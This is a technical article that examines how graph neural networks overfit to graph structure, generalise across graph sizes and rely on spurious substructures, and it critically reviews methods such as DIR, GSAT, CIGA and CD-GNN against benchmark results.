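The paper does not state the feature distribution for this test, although it gives a normal distribution with mean zero for the Sum experiments. A nonzero mean would raise the accuracy, because most sums would then have the same sign. But no single mean can explain the whole table. If each node's contribution to the sum had a mean of 0.6 standard deviations, the accuracy would be about 99.5% on random graphs with p = 0.2, but about 90% on stars, far above the reported 75.9%. Topological weights smaller than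 the theory predicts would not explain the table either. If they were about 0.45 times the root weights, the accuracy would be 76% on stars but only about 92% on those random graphs.

The calculation fits the table better if we assume that the test sets contained no graphs with a feature sum close to zero, where the network is most likely to go wrong. If every sum were at least 0.8 standard deviations from zero, the calculation would give 76% on stars, about 95% and 98% on the two kinds of preferential-attachment graphs, and 99.5% or more on random graphs. This is only a guess, since the paper mentions no such exclusion and the 0.8 cut-off was chosen to match the result for stars. For now, the table is better evidence of which graphs cause more errors than of how many errors to expect.

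### A condition that correct predictions almost always meet

To explain when the network succeeds, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues split its output into two parts. For any chosen degree r′,

f = (1 + rr′)w₁·(x₁ + … + xₙ) + rw₁·((d₁ − r′)x₁ + … + (dₙ − r′)xₙ)

The first part is what the network would output if the same nodes formed an r′-regular graph, and it always has the correct sign. The second part is a remainder that depends on how far the degrees are from r′. If the remainder is no larger in magnitude than the first part for some r′ between 0 and n − 1, it can't flip the sign, so the prediction is correct.

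The theorem is sound, but the accompanying experiment is weak evidence. The researchers found that every test graph the network had classified correctly met the condition, and concluded that closeness to a regular graph is an important determinant of accuracy. However, the condition allows r′ to be chosen separately for each graph after the network's output for that graph is known.

Suppose a network trained on 5-regular graphs is given a star with 20 nodes, where w₁·x is 1 for the centre and adds up to 1 over the leaves. The output is 96 + 6 = 102, which has the correct sign. With r′ = 10, the regular part is 51 × 2 = 102 and the remainder is zero, so by this measure the star is as close as possible to a regular graph. If r′ had been fixed in advance at the star's mean degree of 1.9, the regular part would have been 21 and the remainder 81, so the condition would have failed even though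 the prediction was correct.

A correct prediction for a graph with 20 nodes fails the condition only if the output is more than 192 times w₁·(x₁ + … + xₙ). With normally distributed features of mean zero, this happens for about 5% of correctly classified star graphs and 2 or 3% of correctly classified random graphs with p = 0.5. A wrong prediction cannot meet the condition. Checking the condition is therefore almost the same as checking whether the prediction was correct.

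The description of the check also seems to contain a mistake. According to the description, r′ was chosen to minimise the denominator of the ratio between the remainder and the regular part. That would always make r′ zero, and the ratio would then be about 47 on a typical random graph with p = 0.5, not below 1 as reported. Presumably the researchers minimised the ratio itself.

The claim about regularity is still plausible for other reasons. In the experiment, accuracy fell as the degrees became more uneven, and the calculation explains why. When the features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected accuracy depends only on the coefficient of variation of the weights 1 + rdᵢ. A more convincing check would fix r′ at each graph's mean degree and compare the ratio for correct and incorrect predictions.

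### Why the ratio of the weights is a poor gauge

A ratio of the topological weights' norm to the root weights' norm well above zero is a reasonable sign that the network has not discarded the edges. But the ratio is a poor guide to the network's accuracy, so inspecting it does not replace the test. In the Sum experiments, accuracy was highest on regular graphs, where the theory predicts large ratios.

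The calculation for linear networks shows why. Accuracy depends on how unevenly the graph weights the nodes, which depends on both the ratio and the degrees. On a star with 20 nodes, a ratio of 1 gives an accuracy of about 70%, a ratio of 5 gives 66%, and a ratio of 10 gives 65%. On regular graphs, all three ratios give 100%. Even a small ratio can give low accuracy. On a star with 1,000 nodes, a ratio of 0.1 gives the centre a weight of 100.9 and each leaf a weight of 1.1, and the accuracy is about 62%.

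In networks with several layers, the ratio can also be misleading because it counts hidden units that have little effect on the output. Changing the edges and measuring how much the predictions change avoids these problems.

The same distinction applies to regular graphs. Training on them protects accuracy only while the network keeps receiving regular graphs, and the network still relies on the edges, at least in the linear case. *Cayley Graph Propagation* (2024) repeated the Sum experiment with Cayley graphs, which are regular, on 24 nodes. Networks trained on stars or preferential-attachment graphs were less accurate than those trained on Cayley graphs, and the gap remained even with 4,000 training graphs. The paper takes this as evidence that Cayley graphs are robust to graph overfitting.

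Training on regular graphs can also be a disadvantage when the label does depend on the structure. *Learning to Pool in Graph Neural Networks for Extrapolation* (2021) trained GNNs on one kind of graph at a time and tested them on the others, in three graph-level tasks. Networks trained on random or preferential-attachment graphs extrapolated well, while those trained on 4-regular graphs did poorly. Perhaps regular graphs gave the network too few examples of how varying degrees affect the answer, but trees, whose degrees do vary, also made poor training graphs.

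Regular graphs give no such protection when the labels belong to nodes. If a node's label depends only on its own features, its neighbours' features act as noise even when every node has the same degree. Deleting the edges or replacing one regular graph with another can therefore change the predictions.

### Real networks with edges withheld

The same test works on real data, but the correct answer may then depend on the edges. In *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, Khosla (2026) trained two-layer GNNs on part of a graph and then changed only the edges available at prediction time. The graphs were Cora and PubMed, two homophilic citation networks, and Chameleon, a heterophilic network of Wikipedia articles.

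The table gives the average accuracy on test nodes over five random splits, each with half the nodes used for training. "Separate" means the test nodes kept only the edges among themselves, and "All" means they also kept their edges to training nodes.

| Dataset | Network | Separate | All | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 79.2% | 87.1% | 68.0% |
| Cora | GraphSAGE | 78.3% | 84.3% | 68.7% |
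| Cora | GAT | 77.2% | 83.7% | 69.4% |
| Chameleon | GCN | 46.3% | 59.1% | 39.2% |
| Chameleon | GraphSAGE | 43.7% | 52.5% | 40.9% |
| Chameleon | GAT | 29.9% | 49.7% | 34.2% |
| PubMed | GCN | 86.9% | 87.7% | 86.1% |
| PubMed | GraphSAGE | 87.5% | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| PubMed | GAT | 86.2% | 86.7% | 86.0% |

On Cora, all three networks depend on the edges. GraphSAGE could have ignored them, but its accuracy on the training nodes fell from 100% to 89.1% when Khosla removed them. The edges raise accuracy on the test nodes, so this reliance is not graph overfitting.

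The GAT's results on Chameleon show how much the choice of replacement graph matters. Removing every edge from the separate test graph raised the GAT's accuracy by about 4 points, while restoring the missing edges raised it by about 20. Someone who only removed edges might conclude that they were harmful.

On PubMed, accuracy changed by less than 2 points across all the versions. The predictions may still have changed, because gains and losses can cancel, and Khosla does not report the share of changed predictions. For a GCN on Cora, though, she compared each node's predicted probabilities with all the edges and with none, and found large differences.

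Another comparison suggests that models rely more on edges when the training graph has more of them. Khosla also trained on only a tenth of Cora's nodes. When she chose them at random, the training graph had an average degree of 0.32, and removing the edges at prediction time lowered GraphSAGE's test accuracy by about 4 points. When she chose them by snowball sampling, which starts from a few nodes and repeatedly adds some of their neighbours, the average degree was 1.68 and accuracy fell by about 16 points. For the GCN, which can't treat a node differently from its neighbours, the drop was large both times, at 16 points with random sampling and 18 with snowball sampling.

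We would expect this pattern from the norm argument, because GraphSAGE can learn large topological weights only if the training nodes have neighbours. But the two methods also select different nodes, because snowball sampling favours nodes with many edges. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the edges.

### Graphs of a different size

In practice, the new graphs are often larger than the training graphs. This can affect predictions because larger graphs often have different degrees. In a random graph G(n,p) with p fixed, doubling the number of nodes roughly doubles the average degree. In a preferential-attachment graph, the average degree barely changes, but the largest degree grows.

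*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2020) analyses this using d-patterns, which describe what a GNN with d layers can detect around a node. If all nodes have the same features, a node's 1-pattern is its degree, and its 2-pattern also includes its neighbours' degrees. In general, a node's d-pattern combines its own (d−1)-pattern with those of its neighbours. A GNN with d layers must give the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern. Conversely, for any finite set of d-patterns and any choice of output for each, some GNN with d+2 layers produces those outputs.

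Their main theorem follows from this freedom. Suppose every large test graph contains at least one node whose pattern never occurs in the small training graphs. Then for any graph-level regression task that a GNN can solve, there is a slightly deeper GNN that makes no errors on the training graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. For example, a network that counts edges could output the correct degree for nodes up to the largest degree seen in training, and any value for nodes with a higher degree.

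The theorem proves only that such solutions exist. Similarly, *Learning on Random Balls is Sufficient for Estimating (Some) Graph Parameters* (2021) notes that even when a model that works at every graph size exists, training may not find it.

Edge counting shows how training can miss a solution that works at every size. If every node has the feature 1, the output of a one-layer linear GNN is w₁n + 2w₂|E|, where n is the number of nodes and |E| is the number of edges. The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0.5 count the edges of any graph. But if every training graph has 10 nodes and 15 edges, any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1.5 fit the data, and gradient descent from zero reaches the pair with the smallest norm, w₁ = 0.15 and w₂ = 0.45. On a graph with 100 nodes and 1,650 edges, this network predicts 1,500 edges instead of 1,650.

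Yehudai and colleagues proved that, with insufficiently varied training data, a one-layer GNN that starts from random weights will with probability 1 reach a solution that fails on graphs of other sizes. They also showed that the correct solution is generally not the one with the smallest weights, so ordinary regularisation would not find it. In their problem the network should set the root weights to zero, the reverse of what graph-less labels require, but training uses both sets of weights anyway. In their controlled experiments with synthetic graphs, GNNs tended to reach solutions that failed on large graphs when the small graphs lacked patterns found in the large ones.

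For a graph-less label, errors can become more or less frequent as graphs get larger. For the network trained on 5-regular graphs, predicted accuracy on random graphs with p = 0.5 rises from 93% with 20 nodes to about 98% with 200, because the degrees become more even relative to their mean. On stars, it falls towards 50% as the stars get larger. In both cases, the number of nodes affects accuracy only by changing the spread of the degrees.

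Results on other tasks also vary. In *GraphUniverse* (2025), networks trained on graphs with 50 to 200 nodes lost only about 2% when assigning nodes to communities in graphs with up to 700 nodes. But GIN, which could count all the triangles in graphs of the training sizes, failed on larger graphs, while two more elaborate architectures kept their accuracy. Identifying a node's community depends mostly on its surroundings, whereas the total number of triangles in a larger graph can far exceed any count in the training data.

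The ordinary neural networks inside a GNN may cause part of the difficulty with such totals. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu and colleagues, 2021) showed that feed-forward networks with ReLU quickly become linear outside the range of their training data, so they extrapolate most nonlinear functions badly. It argues that GNNs succeed on larger graphs when the architecture or the features already contain the nonlinear steps that the task needs.

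Graph structure can also change while graph size stays the same. *PATTERN Can Be Solved from Memory* (2026) reports that a GNN scored several points lower on test graphs containing patterns held out of training. Existing theory is of limited help with such cases. *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers know less about how GNNs predict beyond their training data than about which graphs GNNs can tell apart.

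A test on larger graphs changes the nodes as well as the edges, so a drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the edges are responsible. If the label does not depend on the edges, one can isolate their effect by running the frozen network on each large graph twice, once with its own edges and once with the edges of a regular graph on the same nodes. Any difference between the two predictions comes from the edges. Errors in both versions may have another cause, such as feature sums larger than any in the training data.

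## Substructures that correlate with the label only in the training data

Replacing all of a graph's edges shows whether a network uses them, but not which part of the structure it relies on. This matters when one part of each graph determines the label and another part only correlates with the label in the training data. A network that uses the second part relies on a structural shortcut, and only test graphs that break this correlation can reveal it.

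### Two parts of one graph

*Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes such data with four variables. A graph G consists of a causal part C, which determines the label Y, and a non-causal part S. The network receives only G. If C and S vary independently, S carries no information about the label. But if S depends on C, or both depend on a common cause, S predicts the label without influencing it.

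*Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds the environment, meaning the conditions of data collection, such as the laboratory. A new environment changes S but not the relation between C and Y. In the paper, S can arise in two ways. If C and the environment determine S, S adds no information about the label once we know C. If the label and the environment determine S, it can add information even when we know C. For example, chemists might attach the same marker group to every compound that tested active in an assay. The marker then indicates the assay's result even when that result is wrong, which the compound's own active group cannot do.

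Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) state in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* that more observational data is not enough to remove a shortcut. In the marker example, suppose that active and inactive results are equally common, that the active group matches the recorded result 80% of the time, and that the marker matches it 90% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the marker is more likely to be right, so the most accurate rule for these data is to follow the marker, which is right 90% of the time. More compounds from the same laboratory would support the same rule. In a laboratory that attaches markers at random, that rule is right half the time, while following the active group is still right 80% of the time.

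More data also doesn't help if the shortcut has no exceptions. Younesian and colleagues attached one of two motifs (small fixed subgraphs) to random graphs with 50 coloured nodes. The motif determined the class, but every training graph also had one extra node, purple for one class and cyan for the other. On test graphs without the extra nodes, a GCN classified 60.4% correctly, GraphSAGE 56.8%, GIN 52.9% and a GAT 50.9%, where guessing gives 50%. This shortcut was a node feature, and an unusually strong one, because the researchers gave the extra colours a value of 100 instead of 1.

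The claim is weaker when C determines the label exactly and the shortcut has exceptions. A larger training set then contains more exceptions, so an ideal learner would eventually find C. Whether a real network finds C depends on its training.

### Spurious-Motif

Wu and colleagues built the Spurious-Motif dataset for this last case. Each graph consists of a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) joined to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif alone determines the class, but each class also has a matching base. A training graph receives its matching base with probability b and each of the other two with probability (1 − b)/2. In the test set, motifs and bases are paired at random.

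At b = 0.9, a model that uses only the base is right on 90% of the training graphs and 90% of held-out graphs from the same source. On the test set, where every motif is equally likely to have any of the three bases, it is right on 33%. The table compares this model's accuracy with the measured accuracy of a GNN trained in the ordinary way, by minimising the average training error.

| Training pairing | Base-only rule, same source | Base-only rule, test set | Ordinary training, test set |
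|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (b = 1/3) | 33% | 33% | 43.0% |
| b = 0.5 | 50% | 33% | 39.7% |
| b = 0.7 | 70% | 33% | 38.9% |
| b = 0.9 | 90% | 33% | 33.6% |

At b = 0.9, the network does no better than the base-only rule. But the shortcut accounts for only part of the failure, because the network still misclassified 57% of the test graphs when base and class were uncorrelated (first row). The correlation lowers accuracy by about 9 points, and the remaining errors have other causes, probably including graph size. Wu and colleagues also gave the test set larger bases, so its graphs average 89 nodes, compared with 25 in the training set, and all the node features are random.

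Nor does a score of 33.6% prove that the network read the base, because a network that had learned nothing would score the same. A simple check separates these possibilities and needs no new data:

1. Choose a suspected pattern and work out which class it predicts for each graph in an ordinary test set.
2. Divide the test graphs into those where this prediction matches the label and those where it doesn't.
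3. Compare the network's accuracy on the two groups, using graphs of similar size.

With 1,000 test graphs and b = 0.9, the base matches the label in about 900 graphs and doesn't in the other 100. The base-only rule gets all of the first group right and all of the second wrong. A network that uses the motif does equally well on both groups, and one that guesses gets a third of each right. A stronger correlation leaves fewer mismatched graphs to test on. With 100 of them, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so it may be worth collecting more. If there are none, they have to be found or made.

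This check works only for a pattern someone already suspects. Invariant-learning methods don't need a suspected pattern. They try to find the causal part of the graph by searching for a part whose relation to the label stays the same when other things change.

### Swapping the remainder: DIR

Wu and colleagues propose DIR ("discovering invariant rationale"), a method that checks whether a prediction stays the same when the rest of the graph changes.

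1. A GNN scores every edge. The edges with the highest scores (a quarter of them on Spurious-Motif) become the candidate for the causal part, and the others form the remainder.
2. One classifier predicts the label from the candidate. A separate classifier predicts it from the remainder, so that it absorbs any shortcut there.
3. DIR pairs each candidate with remainders from other training graphs. It multiplies the candidate's class scores by factors between 0 and 1, which come from the remainder's prediction.
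4. Training minimises the average error over these pairs, plus a penalty on how much the error varies from one remainder to another.
5. For new graphs, DIR uses only the candidate's prediction.

Each swapped pair keeps the label of the graph that supplied the candidate. This label is correct if the candidate is the motif. If the GNN has selected the base as the candidate instead, the pair keeps the base's usual label, and training reinforces the shortcut. The motif has one advantage over the base, because it matches the label in every training graph, while the base matches it in only 90% of them at b = 0.9.

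DIR reached 47.0% on the test set after balanced training, and 45.5%, 43.4% and 39.9% at b = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. It was 6.3 points ahead of ordinary training at b = 0.9, but it was also 4.0 points ahead after balanced training, where there was no shortcut to remove. Most of the gain at b = 0.9 therefore probably doesn't come from removing the shortcut. The edges DIR selected support this interpretation, since on average only 19% of the five highest-ranked edges belonged to the motif at b = 0.9.

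Wu and colleagues also gave DIR an advantage it would not have in practice by using a validation set without the correlation to decide when to stop training. Someone who doesn't know about a shortcut could not build such a set. For the rival methods that need environment labels, they used random groups of training graphs as the environments. Random groups all contain the same correlation, so those methods had no differences between environments from which to detect the shortcut.

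### Limiting the information in edges: GSAT

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced GSAT, which adds noise to the graph and lets the network pay to remove it. For each edge, a GNN computes a probability p. In every training pass, the edge survives with probability p, and the same GNN predicts the label from the surviving edges. The loss adds a penalty for each edge:

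p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

Here r is a fixed number, usually 0.7. The penalty is zero at p = 0.7, about 0.36 at p = 1 and about 1.20 at p = 0. An edge that makes no difference to the prediction therefore stays at p = 0.7. If randomly dropping an edge would cause errors, its p rises towards 1, and GSAT reports such edges as relevant. Unlike DIR, GSAT doesn't fix in advance how many edges to select.

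Miao and colleagues prove that the causal part is an optimal choice under this kind of information limit. The proof assumes that the label is an invertible function of the causal part, plus noise that is independent of the whole graph. Invertibility means that the label, without the noise, determines the causal part, so each class can have only one causal pattern. Their solubility example violates this condition, since either a hydroxyl or an amino group can make a molecule soluble. The noise condition excludes shortcuts like the chemists' marker, which predicts the assay's errors.

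Even when the conditions hold, the limit on information does little to separate the two parts. On Spurious-Motif, the motif and the base each take one of three forms, so identifying the form of either one takes the same amount of information. The objective favors the motif because it predicts the class better. At b = 1, both would predict the class equally well, and the objective would favor neither.

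### Comparing graphs of the same class: CIGA

Chen and colleagues propose CIGA, which looks for what graphs of the same class have in common. One network selects a subgraph from each input graph, and another predicts the label from that subgraph alone. A contrastive objective trains the selector to choose subgraphs whose vectors are similar when their graphs share a label and different otherwise.

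In Spurious-Motif, two graphs of the same class always have the same motif. They have the same base with probability 0.9² + 2 × 0.05² = 0.815 at b = 0.9, and with probability 0.375 at b = 0.5. Selecting the motif therefore makes the subgraphs within a class more alike than selecting the base would.

This works only if the causal part varies less within a class than the spurious part, which Chen and colleagues explicitly assume. If each class had two equally common motifs, two graphs of the same class would share their motif only half the time, and at b = 0.9 the objective would favour the base.

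### How the methods compare with ordinary training

The first results looked strong. Chen and colleagues reported that CIGA outperformed existing methods by up to 10% in experiments on 16 datasets. Using the same network as Wu and colleagues, GSAT reached 53.1% on Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, compared with 39.9% for DIR and 33.6% for ordinary training.

But Miao and colleagues also tried other networks. One of them, PNA, summarises each node's neighbours in several ways at once, and it did much better without any special method.

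| Network and training | b = 0.5 | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN, ordinary | 39.9% | 39.0% | 38.6% |
| GIN with GSAT | 52.7% | 49.1% | 44.2% |
| DIR | 45.5% | 41.1% | 37.6% |
| PNA, ordinary | 68.2% | 66.4% | 61.4% |
| PNA with GSAT | 68.7% | 64.4% | 57.0% |

At b = 0.9, switching from GIN to PNA raised the accuracy of ordinary training by 23 points, while adding GSAT to GIN raised it by less than 6. Adding GSAT to PNA lowered accuracy by 4 points, and fine-tuning an already trained PNA with GSAT gave 61.5%, about the same as PNA alone. Perhaps PNA was better at recognising motifs. Whatever the reason, Spurious-Motif scores depend heavily on something other than how a method treats shortcuts. In the same experiments, DIR also scored below ordinary GIN on all three non-synthetic datasets, slightly in some cases and clearly in others, although Miao and colleagues had tuned DIR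 extensively.

Later comparisons mostly use GOOD, a benchmark for OOD tests on graphs. GOOD splits each dataset by a named property, such as graph size or a molecule's scaffold (its core of rings and linkers). *GOOD-Motif* follows the design of Spurious-Motif, *GOOD-CMNIST* contains images of coloured digits converted to graphs, and *GOOD-HIV* contains the MolHIV molecules. The test scores below are from *Raising the Bar in Graph OOD Generalization* (2025). IRM, short for invariant risk minimisation, is a general method for finding features on which the same classifier works in every environment.

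| Dataset and shifted property | Ordinary | IRM | DIR | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, base | 60.9 | 64.9 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| Motif, size | 46.6 | 54.5 | 43.1 | 51.9 |
| CMNIST, colour | 26.6 | 29.6 | 22.5 | 25.1 |
| HIV, scaffold | 69.6 | 70.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 |
| HIV, size | 59.2 | 59.9 | 57.7 | 61.8 |

DIR did worse than ordinary training in four of the five tests. CIGA did better in three, by 7 points when the base changed but by less than 3 points on the molecules. Many of the differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which are mostly about 2 to 7 points. IGM, a newer method in the same comparison, did better than ordinary training in all five tests. It reached 74.7% when the base changed, with a standard deviation of 8.5 points.

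IRM's small but consistent lead did not carry over to a regression task. In *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025), networks predicted a chemical property of molecules from the ZINC collection. When the test molecules came from a different range of sizes, the error was 0.233 with ordinary training and 0.584 with IRM. When they had unfamiliar scaffolds, it was 0.166 with ordinary training and 0.231 with IRM. The two methods were nearly equal when the sizes or scaffolds were familiar but their relation to the property had changed. Chen and colleagues had warned that IRM can fail badly if the training environments don't cover the kinds of graphs in the test set.

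*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) also found that some OOD methods did worse than ordinary training on certain datasets. Its method, IDG, had the best score on 15 of 17 datasets from GOOD and a drug-discovery benchmark, over three runs each. Most new methods lead in the paper that introduces them, so independent comparisons would be more informative.

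None of this shows how well ordinary training can do on GOOD when it is carefully tuned. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* gives every method the same architecture and hyperparameters, with the stated aim of isolating the method's effect. But settings that suit one method may not suit another, as the retraining tests showed for graphs with and without edges. The results for PNA suggest that anyone considering an invariant-learning method should first tune several ordinary architectures.

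### Why the data cannot identify the shortcut

A more basic difficulty than weak scores is that different processes can produce the same training data. In the Spurious-Motif training set at b = 0.9, every motif agrees with the label, and so do 90% of the bases. Wu and colleagues generated the graphs by letting the motif determine the label. But the same data could have arisen if the base determined the true class, an unreliable process recorded the wrong class for 10% of the graphs, and someone then attached a motif to each graph according to the recorded class.

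The two processes produce the same distribution of graphs and labels, so any training method will learn the same thing from both. They differ only in a new environment, where the accompanying part occurs at random. The table shows how often each rule would match the recorded label in that environment.

| How the data arose | Rule that reads the motif | Rule that reads the base |
|---|---|---|
| The motif determines the label | 100% | 33% |
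| The base determines it, and the motif came later | 33% | 90% |

A method that selects the motif is right if the first process generated the data and wrong if the second did, and no amount of data from this source would show which one did. Chen and some of the colleagues who had worked on CIGA raised this objection in the 2023 paper that introduced GALA. They argued that the data alone cannot identify the spurious part without environment labels or other assumptions.

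DIR's swaps have the same problem, because they recombine pieces of the same training graphs, and DIR must estimate which part is spurious before swapping it. Its proofs concern real interventions on S and assume that exactly one part of the graph has a stable relation to the label. GSAT's assumption about noise fails for the second process, because one can tell from the motif which labels are wrong. CIGA's assumption also fails, because the base varies within a class while the motif never does.

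Environment labels can show which substructure has the stable relation to the label if the correlation differs between environments. For example, the graphs might come from two laboratories. If the base matches the label 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other, while the motif always matches, the motif has the stable relation. If the base matches 90% of the time in both, while the motif matches 100% of the time in one and 70% in the other, the base has the stable relation. But if the correlations are the same in both laboratories, knowing which one a graph came from doesn't help. Chen and colleagues point out that environment labels are also expensive for graphs, because assigning them often takes expert knowledge.

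One defence of these methods is that every approach to OOD generalisation, including ordinary training, needs assumptions. Chen and colleagues make this point in the CIGA paper and list their own assumptions. The choice of method then depends on which assumption is plausible for a given dataset. Using CIGA requires knowing in advance that the causal part varies less within a class. GALA is meant for cases where nobody knows which part varies more, and according to *Enhancing Distribution and Label Consistency for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), it uses an assistant model to detect the shifts.

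An assistant model could provide a substitute for environment labels. If it had learned to predict the label from the base in Spurious-Motif, its mistakes at b = 0.9 would identify the 10% of graphs whose base doesn't match the label. Comparing these graphs with the others would show that the motif has the stable relation to the label. But if the assistant had learned the motif instead, its mistakes would not identify those graphs. This approach therefore replaces an assumption about the data with one about what the assistant learns first. Networks often learn simple patterns first, but nothing guarantees that the simple pattern is the spurious one, and the house motif is simpler than many bases.

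Knowledge about how the data arose can provide the missing information more directly. For example, a chemist who knows that the marker was added after the assay can identify it as spurious without an algorithm.

### Recurring subgraphs in node classification

So far, the part of a graph that determines the label has been separate from the part that only correlates with it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always so. If a graph consists of several houses arranged in a ring, the houses may determine the label while the ring only correlates with it, and cutting the ring open may damage a house. They exclude such cases from their method.

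When the labels belong to nodes, the two parts often overlap, because the same neighbour can belong to both. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study this on heterophilic graphs in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts*. They call a recurring local pattern an inductive subgraph if its nodes have similar features and its labels follow a regular scheme. They claim that GNNs use such patterns as shortcuts, and that this explains many errors on heterophilic graphs.

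To test this, they used four synthetic graphs made of bases and motifs, in which all the nodes of a subgraph have the same features. They relabelled nodes step by step so that more neighbouring nodes had different labels, and trained three GNNs at each stage. The table gives the average accuracies over five runs for two of the graphs.

| Graph | Share of edges joining different labels | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
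|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.10 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.25 | 88.6% | 89.7% | 80.2% |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.50 | 54.5% | 59.1% | 56.9% |
| BA-Community | 0.26 | 84.2% | 83.9% | 80.1% |
| BA-Community | 0.50 | 71.4% | 73.5% | 68.3% |
| BA-Community | 0.85 | 50.1% | 46.4% | 51.2% |

An explanation method highlighted the cycle around a node in Tree-Cycles both before and after the nodes were relabelled, although the GCN's prediction for that node was wrong after relabelling. Wang and colleagues conclude that the cycle caused the error. However, relabelling also removed much of the information needed to predict the labels. When node features are uninformative, a GNN can use only the graph structure, so it must make the same prediction for nodes with identical surroundings. If relabelling gives those nodes different labels, no GNN can classify them all correctly, whether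 or not it uses a shortcut. A fairer test would add features that determine the new labels, so that a GNN could predict them without the shortcut.

Their theory has a similar gap, because its formula doesn't account for whether the subgraph recurs. The formula gives how much of a node's class signal remains after one round of message passing. Less remains when many of the node's neighbours belong to the recurring subgraph and have labels different from the node's. But the formula only divides the neighbours into two groups, so any group of neighbours with different labels would have the same effect.

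The method they propose, CD-GNN, trains two networks side by side:

1. Masks over the edges and features divide the surroundings of each node into a causal part and a shortcut part. Each network processes one part.
2. The shortcut network's loss gives more weight to examples that it already predicts confidently. In the strongest setting, an example with a predicted probability of 0.9 for the correct class counts nine times as much as one with 0.1, so the network concentrates on easy patterns.
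3. The causal network gives each example the weight Lₛ/(Lₛ + L꜀), where Lₛ and L꜀ are the two networks' losses. If these are 2 and 0.5, the weight is 0.8. If they are 0.1 and 0.5, it is 0.17.
4. CD-GNN shuffles the shortcut vectors among the examples and penalises any remaining statistical dependence between the two sets of vectors.

The formula for the weight in step 3 favours examples that are hard for the shortcut network, although the paper describes it as favouring those that are hard for the causal network. The formula makes more sense, because examples that are hard for the shortcut network are the likely exceptions to the shortcut. Like GALA's assistant, the method works only if the easy pattern is the spurious one. The paper's guarantee that the method helps also assumes that the shortcut has little influence on the causal network after training, which is most of what needs to be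 proved.

Wang and colleagues compared CD-GNN with ten other methods on seven real graphs, with three runs each. It came first on six.

| Dataset | CD-GNN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 67.6% | 63.0% |
| Squirrel | 59.0% | 50.2% |
| Cornell | 73.0% | 79.3% |
| Roman-Empire | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Amazon-Ratings | 44.5% | 42.5% |
| Computers | 88.5% | 84.5% |
| Questions | 97.20% | 97.19% |

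CD-GNN's lead on Squirrel is substantial. On Questions, five of the other methods scored exactly 97.18% with no variation between runs, which suggests that they assigned every node to the larger class. On Computers, the GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 19 points, a sign that its training was unstable. On Roman-Empire, the GAT reached 39.4% and CD-GNN 65.9%, both well below the published 80.9%, noted in an earlier section, for a GAT with extra feed-forward layers.

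Each of the seven tests also used random splits of a single graph. With such splits, a pattern that predicts the labels of the training nodes will usually predict those of the test nodes too, so removing a true structural shortcut should not raise accuracy. The gains may come from better use of informative edges, or from less overfitting to chance patterns. Showing that CD-GNN removes shortcuts would require a test in which the recurring subgraphs no longer correlate with the labels.

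### Spurious correlation without a shift

Zhang and Dai (*SCL-GNN*, 2026) argue that spurious correlations can reduce accuracy even when the training and test data have the same distribution. In their example, a network predicts whether a researcher works on AI. The fields of the researcher's collaborators are a sound basis for the prediction, but the network also learns a coincidental link between studying AI and being a student. It may then misclassify an AI researcher in industry whose collaborators work in a mix of fields.

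Such an error can have two causes. If the substructure correlates with being a student only in a small set of labelled nodes, the correlation is a chance pattern, like those in the Sum task, and more labels would remove it. If the correlation holds throughout the graph, using it will usually improve overall accuracy, though it causes mistakes for some people. Ignoring it can improve accuracy on new nodes from the same source only in the first case, or when the GNN gives it too much weight.

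SCL-GNN computes two scores for each node and scales the first to lie between 0 and 1. One measures the statistical dependence between the node's final vector and the predicted class scores, using the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which can detect nonlinear relations. The other uses gradients to estimate how strongly the vector influences the class scores. The loss for the node is

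max(0, dependence − influence)

Training alternates between the GNN and an auxiliary module that uses this loss to adjust the GNN's weights. The loss doesn't involve labels, so it can also use unlabelled nodes. Zhang and Dai report that SCL-GNN outperforms other methods on real and synthetic data, with and without a distribution shift.

This loss does not obviously single out spurious correlations. If the dependence is 0.8 and the influence is 0.2, the loss is 0.6, but if the influence rises to 0.9, the loss is zero. The loss would therefore not penalise a shortcut that strongly drives the predictions, although the paper's stated aim is to reduce correlations that are irrelevant but influential. The network could even lower its loss by relying more on the shortcut. Any gain in accuracy might come from a general regularising effect. Comparing the loss with a random or reversed version could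 test this.

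## What explanations show about reliance on structure

People can only test for a structural shortcut if they suspect one, and explanation methods can suggest where to look. Given a trained GNN and one of its predictions, these methods score each node or edge by its contribution to that prediction. The simplest method deletes an edge and records how much the output falls. *GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced a method that instead learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge, to look for a small set of edges that preserves the prediction. One reason the paper gives for explaining GNNs is to let people find systematic mistakes before they use a model in the real world.

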